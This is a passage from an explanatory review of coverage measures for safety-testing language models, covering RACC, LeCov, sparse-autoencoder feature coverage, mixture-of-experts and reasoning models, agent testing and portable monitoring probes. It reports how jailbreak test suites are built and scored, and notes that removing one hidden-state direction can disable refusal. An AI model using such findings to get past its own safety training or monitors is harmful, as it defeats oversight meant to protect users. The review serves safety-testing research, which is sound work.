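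Next, the tester subtracts the average of the 100 hidden states, μ₀, from each of them and applies principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining difference at right angles to all the earlier ones. RACC keeps the first 64 directions, v₁ to v₆₄. In Llama-2-7b-chat, each is a list of 4,096 numbers.

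To measure a test prompt x, the tester projects its hidden state h(x) onto each direction:

f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ₀).

The result measures how far the prompt lies from the average calibration prompt along direction j. A prompt that scores zero matches the average along j, but it could still contain something harmful.

This takes little computation, the directions for all four blocks of Llama 2 fit in about 4 megabytes, and the tester doesn't need Meta's training data. RACC also avoids some of the arbitrariness of neuron-level scores. Doubling an intermediate activation and halving its effect changes NC but not the hidden states. Reversing the sign of one hidden-state coordinate throughout the model flips that coordinate in the directions and in the hidden states of both the calibration and test prompts, so the projections don't change.

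### Six scores from the same projections

RACC calculates six scores. Three look at one direction at a time and three look at combinations. Safety feature coverage (SFC) works like NC, with directions in place of neurons:

SFC(T) = |{j : f_j(x) > ε for at least one x in T}| / 64.

Pairwise concept coverage (PCC) asks which pairs of directions a single prompt activates together. With 64 directions there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs:

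PCC(T) = |{(i, j) : f_i(x) > ε and f_j(x) > ε for at least one x in T}| / 2,016.

Semantic cluster coverage (SCC) uses all 64 projections of a prompt as a single vector, v_x. A standard algorithm sorts the calibration prompts into 32 clusters with centres μ₁ to μ₃₂, and SCC is the share of clusters into which at least one test prompt falls:

SCC(T) = |{m : μ_m is the nearest centre to v_x for at least one x in T}| / 32.

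The table lists all six scores with their default settings.

| Score | What it measures the share of | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| SFC | directions on which some prompt exceeds a threshold | threshold 5 |
| TKFC | directions that are among the k strongest for some prompt | k = 2 |
| FIC | sections of each direction's range that some prompt reaches | 10 sections |
| SCC | clusters into which some prompt falls | 32 clusters |
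| PCC | pairs of directions that one prompt activates together | threshold 2.5 |
| CBC | clusters to which some distant prompt belongs | distance 8 |

FIC resembles KMNC, but its ranges come from the calibration set. CBC identifies prompts that lie far from every cluster centre, on the theory that a model's safety training is weakest there.

Suppose that a hidden state had only three numbers, that μ₀ was (1, 2, 0), and that PCA had found three directions:

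v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), v₂ = (−0.8, 0.6, 0), v₃ = (0, 0, 1).

Prompt D has the hidden state (8, 6, 3). Subtracting the average leaves (7, 4, 3), so

f₁(D) = 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.4,

f₂(D) = −0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = −3.2,

f₃(D) = 3.

Only the first projection exceeds 5, so SFC is 1/3. The first and third both exceed 2.5, which covers one of the three pairs, so PCC is also 1/3. Prompt E has the hidden state (−4, 7, 6) and projections of 1, 7 and 6. It covers the second and third directions and the pair they form, raising SFC to 3/3 and PCC to 2/3. Each direction now has a prompt that activates it strongly, but no prompt activates the first and second together. PCC reveals this gap and SFC doesn't. It is the same kind of gap as the missing red nose that neuron coverage can't detect.

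If the calibration prompts had formed three clusters, with centres at (6, 0, 2), (0, 6, 5) and (−5, −2, −4), prompt D would fall into the first and prompt E into the second, so SCC would be 2/3.

The example also shows that the scores depend on an arbitrary choice of sign. PCA can't determine which way a direction points, so (0.8, −0.6, 0) would serve equally well as v₂. The second projection would then be 3.2 for prompt D and −7 for prompt E. SFC would drop from 3/3 to 2/3 and PCC would rise from 2/3 to 3/3, although the model and prompts are the same. Wei and colleagues describe f_j as a magnitude, and ignoring its sign would solve the problem, but their formula keeps the sign.

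### Harmless prompts, paraphrases and jailbreak prompts

Wei and colleagues designed RACC so that its score should rise a lot when successful jailbreak prompts are added to a test suite, but barely rise when paraphrases or harmless prompts are added. To test this, they started with a suite of plain harmful requests from either SORRY-Bench or ORBench-Toxic, a collection of several thousand harmful prompts in ten categories. They then added the same number of prompts of one kind: further harmful requests, paraphrases written by Vicuna, harmless instructions, or successful jailbreak prompts.

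For comparison, the researchers calculated five neuron-level criteria (NC, TKNC, TKNP, TFC and NLC). The table shows the average percentage rise across RACC's six scores or, where marked, across the five neuron-level criteria.

| Benchmark | Model | Further harmful requests | Paraphrases | Harmless prompts | Successful jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | Vicuna | 7.62 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 7.63 |
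| SORRY-Bench | Llama 2 | 4.82 | 2.21 | 0.69 | 8.27 |
| SORRY-Bench | Qwen | 5.02 | 1.70 | 0.59 | 7.11 |
| SORRY-Bench | average | 5.82 | 1.74 | 0.76 | 7.67 |
| SORRY-Bench | average, neuron-level | 8.75 | 7.77 | 21.56 | 9.60 |
| ORBench-Toxic | Vicuna | 9.08 | 6.31 | 2.51 | 12.50 |
| ORBench-Toxic | Llama 2 | 12.77 | 7.78 | 3.77 | 20.50 |
| ORBench-Toxic | Qwen | 11.20 | 6.14 | 1.75 | 20.67 |
| ORBench-Toxic | average | 11.02 | 6.74 | 2.68 | 17.89 |
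| ORBench-Toxic | average, neuron-level | 7.90 | 21.65 | 43.26 | 12.89 |

Harmless prompts raised the neuron-level average by 21.56% on SORRY-Bench and 43.26% on ORBench-Toxic, but raised RACC by only 0.76% and 2.68%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because RACC's scores can't exceed 1. SCC averaged 0.83 on SORRY-Bench before the team added the prompts, so it couldn't have risen by more than about 20%. TKNP and TFC are counts with no such cap. TKNC started at about 0.01, so even a small absolute increase is large as a percentage. NC was already at 0.99 or 1.00, so it had almost no room to rise with any kind of prompt.

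Comparing different prompts under the same score is safer, and it shows that RACC's advantage doesn't depend on the scores' scales. On SORRY-Bench, harmless prompts raised the neuron-level average about two and a half times as much as further harmful requests did, but raised RACC about an eighth as much. On ORBench-Toxic, they raised the neuron-level average more than five times as much, and RACC about a quarter as much.

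The team also replaced some of the original requests with harmless prompts, keeping the suite the same size. This lowered RACC by 4.90% on SORRY-Bench and 9.57% on ORBench-Toxic, while the neuron-level average rose by 16.76% and 30.35%. A tester who relied on the neuron-level average would have wrongly concluded that the harmless prompts made the safety test more thorough.

The results for paraphrases are weaker. On ORBench-Toxic, paraphrases raised RACC by 6.74%, more than half as much as new harmful requests did. TKFC didn't distinguish the two, rising by 15.36% for paraphrases and 15.19% for new requests. It was also the most sensitive of the six scores to harmless prompts on that benchmark, probably because it has no threshold and counts the two strongest directions for every prompt, even a harmless one.

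### Does RACC detect missing kinds of harm?

Earlier tests showed that NBC rises when a suite includes a second category of text, but they didn't use categories of harm. Wei and colleagues built suites of 100 prompts from two, five or all ten categories of ORBench-Toxic. Moving from two categories to ten raised RACC by 70.27% on Llama 2, 49.11% on Vicuna and 37.30% on Qwen. On Llama 2, SFC rose from 0.17 to 0.33. The neuron-level average rose only 1.12% across the three models.

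This is the strongest result in RACC's favour, since all the suites had the same number of prompts. A developer could use the score to notice that a large safety suite covers only a few subjects, though with ten labelled categories they could just count how many the suite includes. RACC would be more useful for prompts without labels, or for differences within a category that labels don't record.

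The team also tested whether RACC can help choose prompts from a large collection. Half of each collection consisted of paraphrases and harmless instructions, and the rest were worth testing. The researchers divided the prompts into batches and selected first the batches that added the most coverage. When they had selected half the batches using RACC, 70.0% of the chosen SORRY-Bench prompts and 67.1% of the chosen ORBench-Toxic prompts were worth testing. With neuron-level coverage, the averages were 25.3% and 37.6%, both lower than the roughly 50% expected from random selection.

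A second selection test used attacks on SORRY-Bench topics, and 70% of those attacks had failed. Halfway through the batches, RACC had found an average of 110.3 successful attacks, compared with 88.7 for the neuron-level average. It had also reached 37.3 topics, compared with 33.1. The difference was smaller on Llama 2, where RACC had found 81 successful attacks, compared with 72.

This test comes closer than most to measuring whether coverage can distinguish failures from refusals. But each batch contained only one topic, and models answer some topics much more readily than others. RACC may have ranked the topics models answer most readily first, without identifying which prompts within a topic would succeed.

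RACC also worked on a larger version of Vicuna, with 13 billion parameters. Harmless prompts raised RACC by 0.14% on SORRY-Bench and 1.27% on ORBench-Toxic, while they raised the neuron-level average by 29.35% and 14.22%. Successful jailbreak prompts raised RACC by 5.88% and 5.14%, compared with 3.25% and 5.04% for additional harmful requests. RACC therefore hardly distinguished jailbreaks from additional harmful requests on ORBench-Toxic.

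### Successful jailbreaks don't reliably stand out

On the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna with SORRY-Bench, successful jailbreak prompts raised RACC by 7.63% and further harmful requests raised it by 7.62%. The paper reports results for the same model, benchmark and default settings three more times, in tests of RACC's settings. The results differ, presumably because each test used different random prompts. The last row is the average of six scores that Wei and colleagues published separately.

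| Experiment | Further harmful requests | Paraphrases | Harmless prompts | Successful jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 7.62 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 7.63 |
| Size of calibration set | 5.76 | 2.79 | 0.22 | 10.20 |
| Number of directions | 7.65 | 6.35 | 5.01 | 7.94 |
| Thresholds | 7.51 | 1.62 | 1.32 | 4.53 |

In all four experiments, harmless prompts and paraphrases added less coverage than new harmful requests. Successful jailbreak prompts added much more than further harmful requests in one experiment, about the same in two, and less in the last. In the threshold experiment on ORBench-Toxic, jailbreak prompts raised RACC by 2.89% and further harmful requests raised it by 7.03%, the reverse of the main result. The paper's text nonetheless describes jailbreak prompts as consistently and substantially increasing coverage more in these threshold tests.

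So the evidence that RACC favours successful jailbreaks is weak for Vicuna. The main results for Llama 2 are more encouraging, at 8.27% against 4.82% and 20.50% against 12.77%, but the paper reports no repeated runs for them. If results on Llama 2 vary as much between runs as those on Vicuna, the smaller gap could be due to chance.

It is also unclear what the comparison measures, because the paper describes the jailbreak prompts only as successful ones from the remaining pool and doesn't say whether they use special templates. If they are plain requests that the model happened to answer, many of the further harmful requests would also have succeeded on Vicuna, which fulfils more unsafe requests than Llama 2. The two groups would then overlap, so a small difference between them would be unsurprising.

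On Qwen, some scores were already at or near the maximum of 1.00. SFC was 0.99 and PCC was 1.00 on the original SORRY-Bench suite, and both were 1.00 on ORBench-Toxic. Thresholds that suit Vicuna and Llama 2 are evidently too low for Qwen, and NC has the same problem when it is applied to a different model. Wei and colleagues propose calculating the thresholds from the calibration set, for example by setting the SFC threshold so that 90% of the projections fall below it. They report results for this adaptive version only on Vicuna, so its effect on the saturated Qwen scores is unknown.

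### What do the directions represent?

The directions PCA finds among harmful prompts can reflect differences in wording, length or subject as well as in the kind of harm. To find out what the directions mean, Wei and colleagues examined the prompts that projected furthest onto Vicuna's calibrated directions. They named five of the 64 directions after deception, harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

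The names fit the examples, but the directions may partly represent how a request is phrased. Both examples for the deception direction ask the model to write a tutorial or guide. Both for sexual content begin "Explain the concept of", and both for violence ask how to make something at home. The team could test this by phrasing requests for one kind of harm in several ways, and requests for several kinds of harm in the same way.

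A high score also doesn't require a dangerous prompt. The prompt that added most to PCC was a question about how the model protects users' data from hackers. It activated 24 directions at once and so covered 276 pairs, nearly 14% of the total. It comes from a benchmark of toxic prompts, but most people would consider it reasonable.

The harmless prompts in the main experiment were ordinary instructions, which look very different from the calibration prompts. A harder test would use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as Meta's example of a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. If these raised RACC as much as real requests for drugs, the score would be measuring how dangerous a prompt looks. RACC's experiments also don't put harmless requests into jailbreak templates, so they don't answer the question that Zhou and colleagues' results left open.

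### The tester decides which harms count

The calibration set determines what RACC can measure. To test this, Wei and colleagues divided the ten ORBench-Toxic categories into five pairs and built a calibration set from one pair at a time. They then scored suites of 100 prompts from two categories. One suite matched both calibration categories, another matched one, and the last matched neither.

On Llama 2, RACC was 13.27% lower for the half-matching suite than for the fully matching one, and 32.78% lower for the suite with no matching category. The drops were 12.70% and 33.15% on Vicuna, and 6.37% and 14.68% on Qwen. Wei and colleagues present this as evidence that RACC measures the particular harms it was calibrated on, rather than just detecting unusual prompts.

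The same result means that a high coverage score can hide gaps in a test suite. If the calibration set contains nothing about self-harm, a suite loses no coverage for leaving out self-harm prompts, and adding them might raise the score only a little or not at all. RACC can reveal that a suite neglects a harm only if someone thought to include that harm in the calibration set.

A moderate score also does not mean that a suite tested the intended harms. On Llama 2, a suite about two entirely different harms still scored about two thirds as high as the matching suite. The directions evidently represent much that different harmful prompts have in common.

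The number of calibration prompts also matters. On Vicuna with SORRY-Bench, when only 10 prompts were used for calibration, coverage rose by 0.73% for successful jailbreak prompts and 1.71% for further harmful requests, although the jailbreak prompts should have produced the larger rise. With 20 prompts the order was correct, at 4.56% and 3.70%. The 10-prompt set failed partly because 10 hidden states, once their average is subtracted, can differ along at most nine directions, so PCA can't find 64. Twenty prompts give at most 19 directions, which was enough here to get the order right but can hardly represent 44 topics.

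Even 100 calibration prompts can't supply more than 99 directions. The team also reports results for 128 directions, but the extra 29 can't describe any differences among those prompts. A tester who wanted finer distinctions would need more prompts and would have to decide which harms they should cover.

### LeCov adds attention and uncertainty

*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage of neurons and other parts of the model. It proposes nine coverage criteria and tests them on Vicuna and on Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The experiments concern false and toxic replies, not jailbreaks. A different team created SORRY-Bench.

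Four of LeCov's criteria measure attention. Each head in an attention layer outputs a vector. LeCov summarises the numbers in that vector by their mean, their variance or one of two measures of the shape of their distribution, then scores each summary the way KMNC scores a neuron.

Three criteria count neurons during the reply. Instant hyperactive neuron coverage (IHNC) works like NC, but a neuron counts as covered if it exceeds the threshold at any step of the reply. A second criterion applies TKNC at every step, and a third requires a neuron to exceed the threshold more than a chosen number of times. The first two can detect a brief burst of activity in the middle of a reply, but all three can rise simply because a reply is longer.

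The last two criteria measure uncertainty. One uses the entropy of the token probabilities,

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v),

which is low when the model strongly favours one token and high when it considers many about equally likely. The other uses the average likelihood of the output. Both divide the range of values into sections and count how many the suite reaches. They need only token probabilities.

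To check whether the criteria reflect variety, Xie, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 test questions from starting questions in one, two, three or all categories of TruthfulQA. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, coverage of the most active neurons rose from 0.188 with one category to 0.202 with two, 0.217 with three and 0.321 with all. IHNC was already 0.908 with one category, so it had little room to rise, and it reached 0.996 with all. These results agree with the earlier evidence that neuron-level coverage rises with the variety of the input.

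Coverage gave more striking results when the team used it to search for failures. They changed questions at random, for instance by replacing, deleting or swapping words, and kept those that increased coverage for further changes. On Llama-2-7B, searches guided by the nine criteria caused failures in 76% of tests on average, compared with 57% for the other methods. On Vicuna, the figures were 49% and 43%. For one set of factual questions, IHNC reached 86% on Llama 2, while a search that kept questions at random reached 60%.

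That is a much larger gain than Ren and colleagues found when NC guided a search on classification tasks. Part of the gain may arise because deleting or swapping words can make a question unanswerable, and a model that answers anyway may produce a false statement. The result supports using internal activity to look for false answers, but a jailbreak is a different failure, in which the model gives a harmful reply that may be accurate.

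No LeCov criterion worked best in every case. When the team used coverage to choose questions from existing sets, the uncertainty criteria did worse than random choice on Vicuna for one set of factual questions, with an error of about 0.67 compared with about 0.56. Unlike RACC, LeCov can't separate safety from everything else the model does, so it doesn't solve the problem of harmless prompts.

### Counting the features of a sparse autoencoder

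A sparse autoencoder could provide a much longer list of concepts than RACC does, without starting from a list of harms. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's hidden state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. The aim is for each feature to respond to one recognisable thing, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. In the version described by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, the autoencoder calculates feature activations z from a hidden state x and then tries to reconstruct x from them:

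z = ReLU(xW), x̂ = zWᵀ.

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights W to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous feature activations. A language model can then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describe what they have in common.

Li, Wu and colleagues use these features to measure the variety of training data. A language model picks out the features relevant to a task, and the coverage score is

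FAC = (relevant features that the new data activate) / (relevant features that a large reference collection activates).

In the work on detecting toxic requests, one feature responded to questions about robbery and another to questions about cheating in exams. A third responded to the word "According", and the language model marked it as irrelevant. Filtering out such features addresses a weakness of RACC, whose directions may mix the type of harm with a request's wording.

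The score correlated at 0.95 with how well a model detected toxic requests after training on the data. When the team kept the number of new examples at 200, performance still rose as the data covered more of the missing features, so the amount of data doesn't explain the whole relationship. But these results are about training data. Examples that teach a model to recognise many kinds of toxicity won't necessarily expose many weaknesses when used as prompts, and the team didn't test for jailbreaks.

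*Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies the same idea to test suites, describing each benchmark by the set of features it activates. If many prompts in a benchmark activate the same features, the benchmark is redundant. If two benchmarks activate mostly the same features, they probably test similar abilities.

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, look for concepts that benchmarks miss. They average each feature's activation over the tokens of a prompt and compare its total in a benchmark with the average for all features:

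coverage of concept c = (total activation of c) / (average total activation per concept).

A value of 1 means the benchmark activates the concept as much as its average concept. The team found that a suite of ten common benchmarks entirely missed 314 of Llama 3.1 8B's concepts, about 1%. These included legal concepts and concepts about the model's own role. One of the least covered concepts was about keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay. It matters for safety, but a tester might not have thought to list it.

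A tester still has to decide which gaps matter. A language model classified only 4.9% to 34.5% of the concepts in the Llama dictionary as relevant to any given benchmark. Bohacek and colleagues also acknowledge that they can find gaps only in concepts that the autoencoder represents. This is less restrictive than RACC, because the dictionary comes from a broad range of text instead of 100 chosen prompts, but a harm can still be missing from it.

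### Would another autoencoder find the same gaps?

A list of missing concepts is useful only if it describes the model rather than the particular autoencoder, and it may not. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) found that the share of features activated at least once varied widely with the model, layer and dictionary size. Some autoencoders at the first layer reached over 99% with thousands of prompts, while those at deeper layers reached less. Some features may never activate on realistic text, so even a varied suite can't always reach full coverage.

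Autoencoders trained on the same model can also learn different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens each with one trained on 500 million. They counted two features as the same only if each was the other's best match and they were closely aligned both in how the autoencoder detects them and in how it uses them to rebuild the hidden state. For one common design on the model Gemma-2-2B, 2.20% of features matched at 5 million tokens and 28.86% at 50 million. A simpler design reached 47.26%.

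The reconstructions were already close to those of the 500-million-token autoencoder, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are the same. One moderately aligned pair matched a feature for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code. A tester using the first autoencoder might report a gap in medicine that a tester using the second would miss, because the second had no matching feature.

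These figures reflect both the change in data and the retraining of the autoencoder, so they don't measure repeatability alone. But *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites earlier work in which only about 30% of features were shared when researchers repeated the training with a different random starting point. It also cites a study in which autoencoders with random features did as well as trained ones on several standard tests. Choosing the best available autoencoder doesn't solve the problem, because the tests used to rank them can be unreliable too. Two of the six tests Chanin examined failed basic checks, and one of those two sometimes gave an autoencoder a worse score the longer it had trained.

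RACC is easier to repeat because the same calibration prompts and weights give the same directions, apart from their signs, although a different sample of 100 prompts would give somewhat different ones. With autoencoders, the instability may be less serious for groups of features than for individual ones. Ghosh and colleagues cite research suggesting that features which change from one training run to the next still occupy similar regions of the hidden-state space. A tester could therefore train several autoencoders, group their features by subject, and report a gap only when the same subject is missing from all of them. None of these autoencoder studies used Llama 2 or Vicuna, so comparing such a score with RACC on the same model would require a new experiment.

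## Do results from Llama 2 and Vicuna hold for newer models?

The broad finding from Llama 2 and Vicuna, that coverage rises with the variety of a test suite, probably holds for newer models, but the particular scores, thresholds and layer choices probably don't. The evidence is indirect, because Zhou and colleagues, Ren and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all measured coverage on models that are dense, meaning they use every unit for every token, and that don't write out their reasoning before answering. The leading open-weight models of late 2026 differ in both ways.

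### How far open-weight models have moved

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 400 times as many as the smallest Llama 2. Moonshot AI's public description, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and room for about a million tokens of text, compared with 32 layers and 4,096 tokens for the smallest Llama 2. Kimi K3 also reads images, always reasons in writing before it replies, and is meant for long tasks that involve software tools. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The company released those weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

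A model this size is too large for most university groups to run. Even in the four-bit format that Moonshot uses, the weights are about 1.4 terabytes. They would nearly fill 18 of the 80-gigabyte cards Meta used to train Llama 2, leaving little room for activations.

Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes 2025 as the year Alibaba's Qwen replaced Llama as the default open model. Fortune (2026) gave download figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models: 227 million for Meta in 2026, 418 million for Google, and more than 3 billion for Alibaba in six months. Meta's total includes Llama 3 and later models, so Llama 2 must account for only part of it, and a weakness that exists only in Llama 2 now affects few people.

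### Why new safety papers still include them

Safety researchers have been slower to switch to newer models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (September 2026) tests attacks and defences on Vicuna-7b-v1.5, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3.1-8B. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (June 2026) reports results on Vicuna-7B, and *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) compares combinations of attack and defence on the same model.

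Other papers use small versions of Llama 3, Qwen, Google's Gemma or OpenAI's GPT-OSS. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 and 3.2, citing their popularity, low training cost and ease of comparison. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, says Chinese open models are becoming "important research samples for overseas institutions", according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). This is easier to believe of the small Qwen models, which run on one graphics card, than of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

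Studies outside safety research often test old models too. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compare language models, most of them journal articles. In 2026, the median age of the tested model was 531 days, and a quarter of the publications tested a model more than 1,048 days old. A September 2026 paper that tests Llama 2 uses a model about 1,150 days old, which is older than most but not rare.

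The original reasons for using Llama 2 and Vicuna still apply. They take little compute to run, the tools already exist, and researchers can compare new results with years of earlier ones. Attacks on Vicuna also succeed often, so a researcher who wants to study successful attacks can collect hundreds of them, while a newer model may produce only a handful.

New results may not be directly comparable with earlier ones, even when the weights are identical. Meta once recommended a safety system prompt for Llama 2 but later withdrew it, so *CASCADE* runs the model without one, while some older papers used it. The choice of judge can matter even more. In *TeleAI-Safety*, the measured success rate of the GCG attack on Vicuna-7B ranged from 10% to 91% depending on which model judged the replies.

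### Mixture-of-experts models leave most units idle

In Llama 2, every token passes through the same feed-forward layer in each block. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In the standard design that *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes, the router takes the hidden state x and calculates one score per expert,

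s = W_r x + b_r,

where W_r and b_r are learned in training. The model then runs only the k experts with the highest scores. The rest calculate nothing for that token.

The table compares Llama 2 with four such models. One of them, A.X K2, comes from a South Korean government project (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Layers | Experts chosen per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
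| Llama-2-7b-chat | 7 billion | 7 billion | 32 | no experts |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 24 | 4 of 32 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 48 | 8 of 128 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 61 | 8 of 256 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 93 | 16 of 896 |

Suppose a tester counts the neurons inside the experts and, like Zhou and colleagues, looks only at the last token of each prompt. On Kimi K3, one prompt can then cover at most 16/896, or 1.8%, of the neurons in these experts. (Two further experts in each layer always run.) If the router chose at random, a suite of 100 prompts would reach

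1 − (1 − 16/896)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 83%

of the experts in a layer, and the neurons in the others would count as uncovered whatever the threshold. Llama 2 has no such ceiling. If the tester instead counts a neuron as covered when it fires at any token, a single text of 500 tokens would reach nearly every expert. The same suite could therefore get a very low or a very high score, depending on the rule for tokens.

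Real routers don't choose experts at random. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that most of the neurons it selected for a subject area are in a minority of the experts, and that many experts hold few or none. A test suite about weapons and fraud may therefore leave the experts for other subjects idle. Those idle experts would lower the score, but they wouldn't be a gap in a safety test.

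Routing also seems to depend much more on the subject of a request than on whether the model refuses it. *RARE* (2026) paired harmful requests with both a refusal and a compliant reply, and measured which experts the model used for each. Changing the reply from refusal to compliance altered the routing much less than changing the request did. Harmless translation and coding tasks kept nearly the same routing when the researchers altered them to make the model refuse. As with coverage on Llama 2, counting experts would therefore mostly measure the range of subjects in the test suite, and would make it hard to tell failures from refusals.

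Some models have experts that respond mainly to harmful prompts, but they aren't a dependable unit for measuring coverage. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compared how often each expert was the router's first choice for harmful and for harmless prompts, and used entropy to measure how widely the differences were spread across experts. Entropy was lower for GPT-OSS (1.42) and OLMoE (1.66), where a few experts accounted for much of the difference, and higher for Mixtral (3.17), where the difference was spread over many. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, so each one probably handles many subjects.

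The number of active experts can change without much effect on performance. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) cut the experts that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B runs per token from eight to four, which halved the number of expert neurons each token could activate. In one configuration, accuracy on 2,000 questions went from 81.65% to 81.30%, a difference that could be chance, although 191 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

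Some coverage criteria avoid most of this. Zhou and colleagues counted only the outputs of whole layers, and a mixture-of-experts layer adds up its experts' results into one vector with no idle units. RACC, the criterion based on safety directions, uses hidden states, so it has the same advantage. Ren and colleagues also count the intermediate activations inside the feed-forward layers as neurons, so their version of NC would be the hardest to adapt. A tester would also have to find the best layers again. NC worked best in Llama 2's attention layers, but Kimi K3 has two kinds of attention layer, 69 of one and 24 of the other.

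### Reasoning models can decide after the prompt ends

Zhou and colleagues' last-token rule suits chat models, which start to reply as soon as the prompt ends. A reasoning model works through the problem in a chain of thought, which may run to thousands of tokens, before it answers.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether a model's chain of thought affects whether it refuses. They gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five chains of thought per prompt and five final answers per chain, and scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In all four models, scores varied substantially less within one chain than across all five. If the models had decided before they began to reason, the variation should have been about the same. In GPT-OSS-20B, the chain almost completely determined the outcome.

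For some prompts, one chain of thought led to refusal and another to compliance. The model's activations at the last prompt token are identical in both cases because neither chain has started yet. A coverage score that uses only that token therefore can't distinguish compliance from refusal on these prompts.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for where in the chain the outcome was decided, using 32 prompts of this kind. They cut each chain after one sentence, two sentences and so on, and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one request about identity theft, the average score was 0.98 when the model's opening treated the question as its own and 0.00 when it noted that someone else was asking. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became clear more gradually. The researchers chose these prompts because their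 outcomes depended on the chain, and some prompts drew a refusal every time, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

There may be no single better token at which to measure refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a probe to estimate from the hidden state at each token how likely the model is to refuse. In reasoning models with poor safety scores, this estimate dropped sharply at the end of the reasoning, but it dropped little or even rose in Microsoft's Phi and Qwen3's reasoning version.

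Newer safety training adds to the difficulty. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall safety rules and apply them as it reasons. Llama 2's training directly rewarded safe replies or had the model imitate them. Earlier research found that removing a single direction from the hidden states of ordinary chat models reliably turns off refusal. When Yamaguchi and colleagues tried this on their four reasoning models, it increased compliance with harmful requests, but less reliably, and typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in one such model depends on both the hidden states and the written reasoning. A criterion like RACC, which takes its directions from the hidden states of prompts, might still detect the kind of harm in a request but miss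 much of what determines the response.

### Agents need more than one prompt

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as searching the web, running code and reading the results. The user's prompt may be harmless, and the agent may still fail forty steps later, after reading a malicious web page or by deleting the wrong file. By then, its input includes tool results that the tester didn't write. Two runs of the same prompt can also take different paths, so a test suite's coverage depends on which paths the agent took.

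Testers could add up activations over a whole run, but long runs would score higher simply for being long. Researchers have instead proposed counting actions. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines five kinds of coverage, of which the simplest is

tool coverage = (tools the agent used in the tests) / (tools available to it).

An agent that has ten tools and uses three scores 0.30. Like NC, this score doesn't measure how thoroughly the tests exercised each unit, because one trivial call counts as much as a hundred varied ones. For systems of several agents, *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) also tracks which agents the tests reached, which tasks those agents passed to each other, and which permitted and restricted tool connections the tests covered.

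None of these has become standard. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that no widely accepted measure of test adequacy exists for agents. Existing tests also miss much of the ordinary code around the model. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined branches in agent software whose outcome depends on the model's output. Of the 165 branches that handle tool actions, existing tests had exercised every outcome for 63 and no outcome for 64, and this was the best-covered type of component. A tester could achieve excellent neuron coverage of the model without ever running the code that stops a forbidden action.

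### Do internal measurements carry over between models?

The best recent evidence comes from probes rather than coverage. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (October 2026), Bakker and Louizos asked whether a probe trained on one model works on another without retraining.

Probes trained on ordinary activations did no better than guessing when researchers moved them between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They failed because each model arranges information in its own way, even though both have the same number of layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Llama-2-7b-chat's hidden states are also that length, so a tester could apply RACC's Llama 2 directions to either newer model without causing a software error, but the scores would probably be meaningless. The tester has to calculate new directions for each model.

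Bakker and Louizos got around this by describing each text by its relation to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. They join the hidden states from all of a model's layers into one long vector g(x) and calculate its angle to the vector for each anchor a:

s(x, a) = arccos( g(x) · g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) ).

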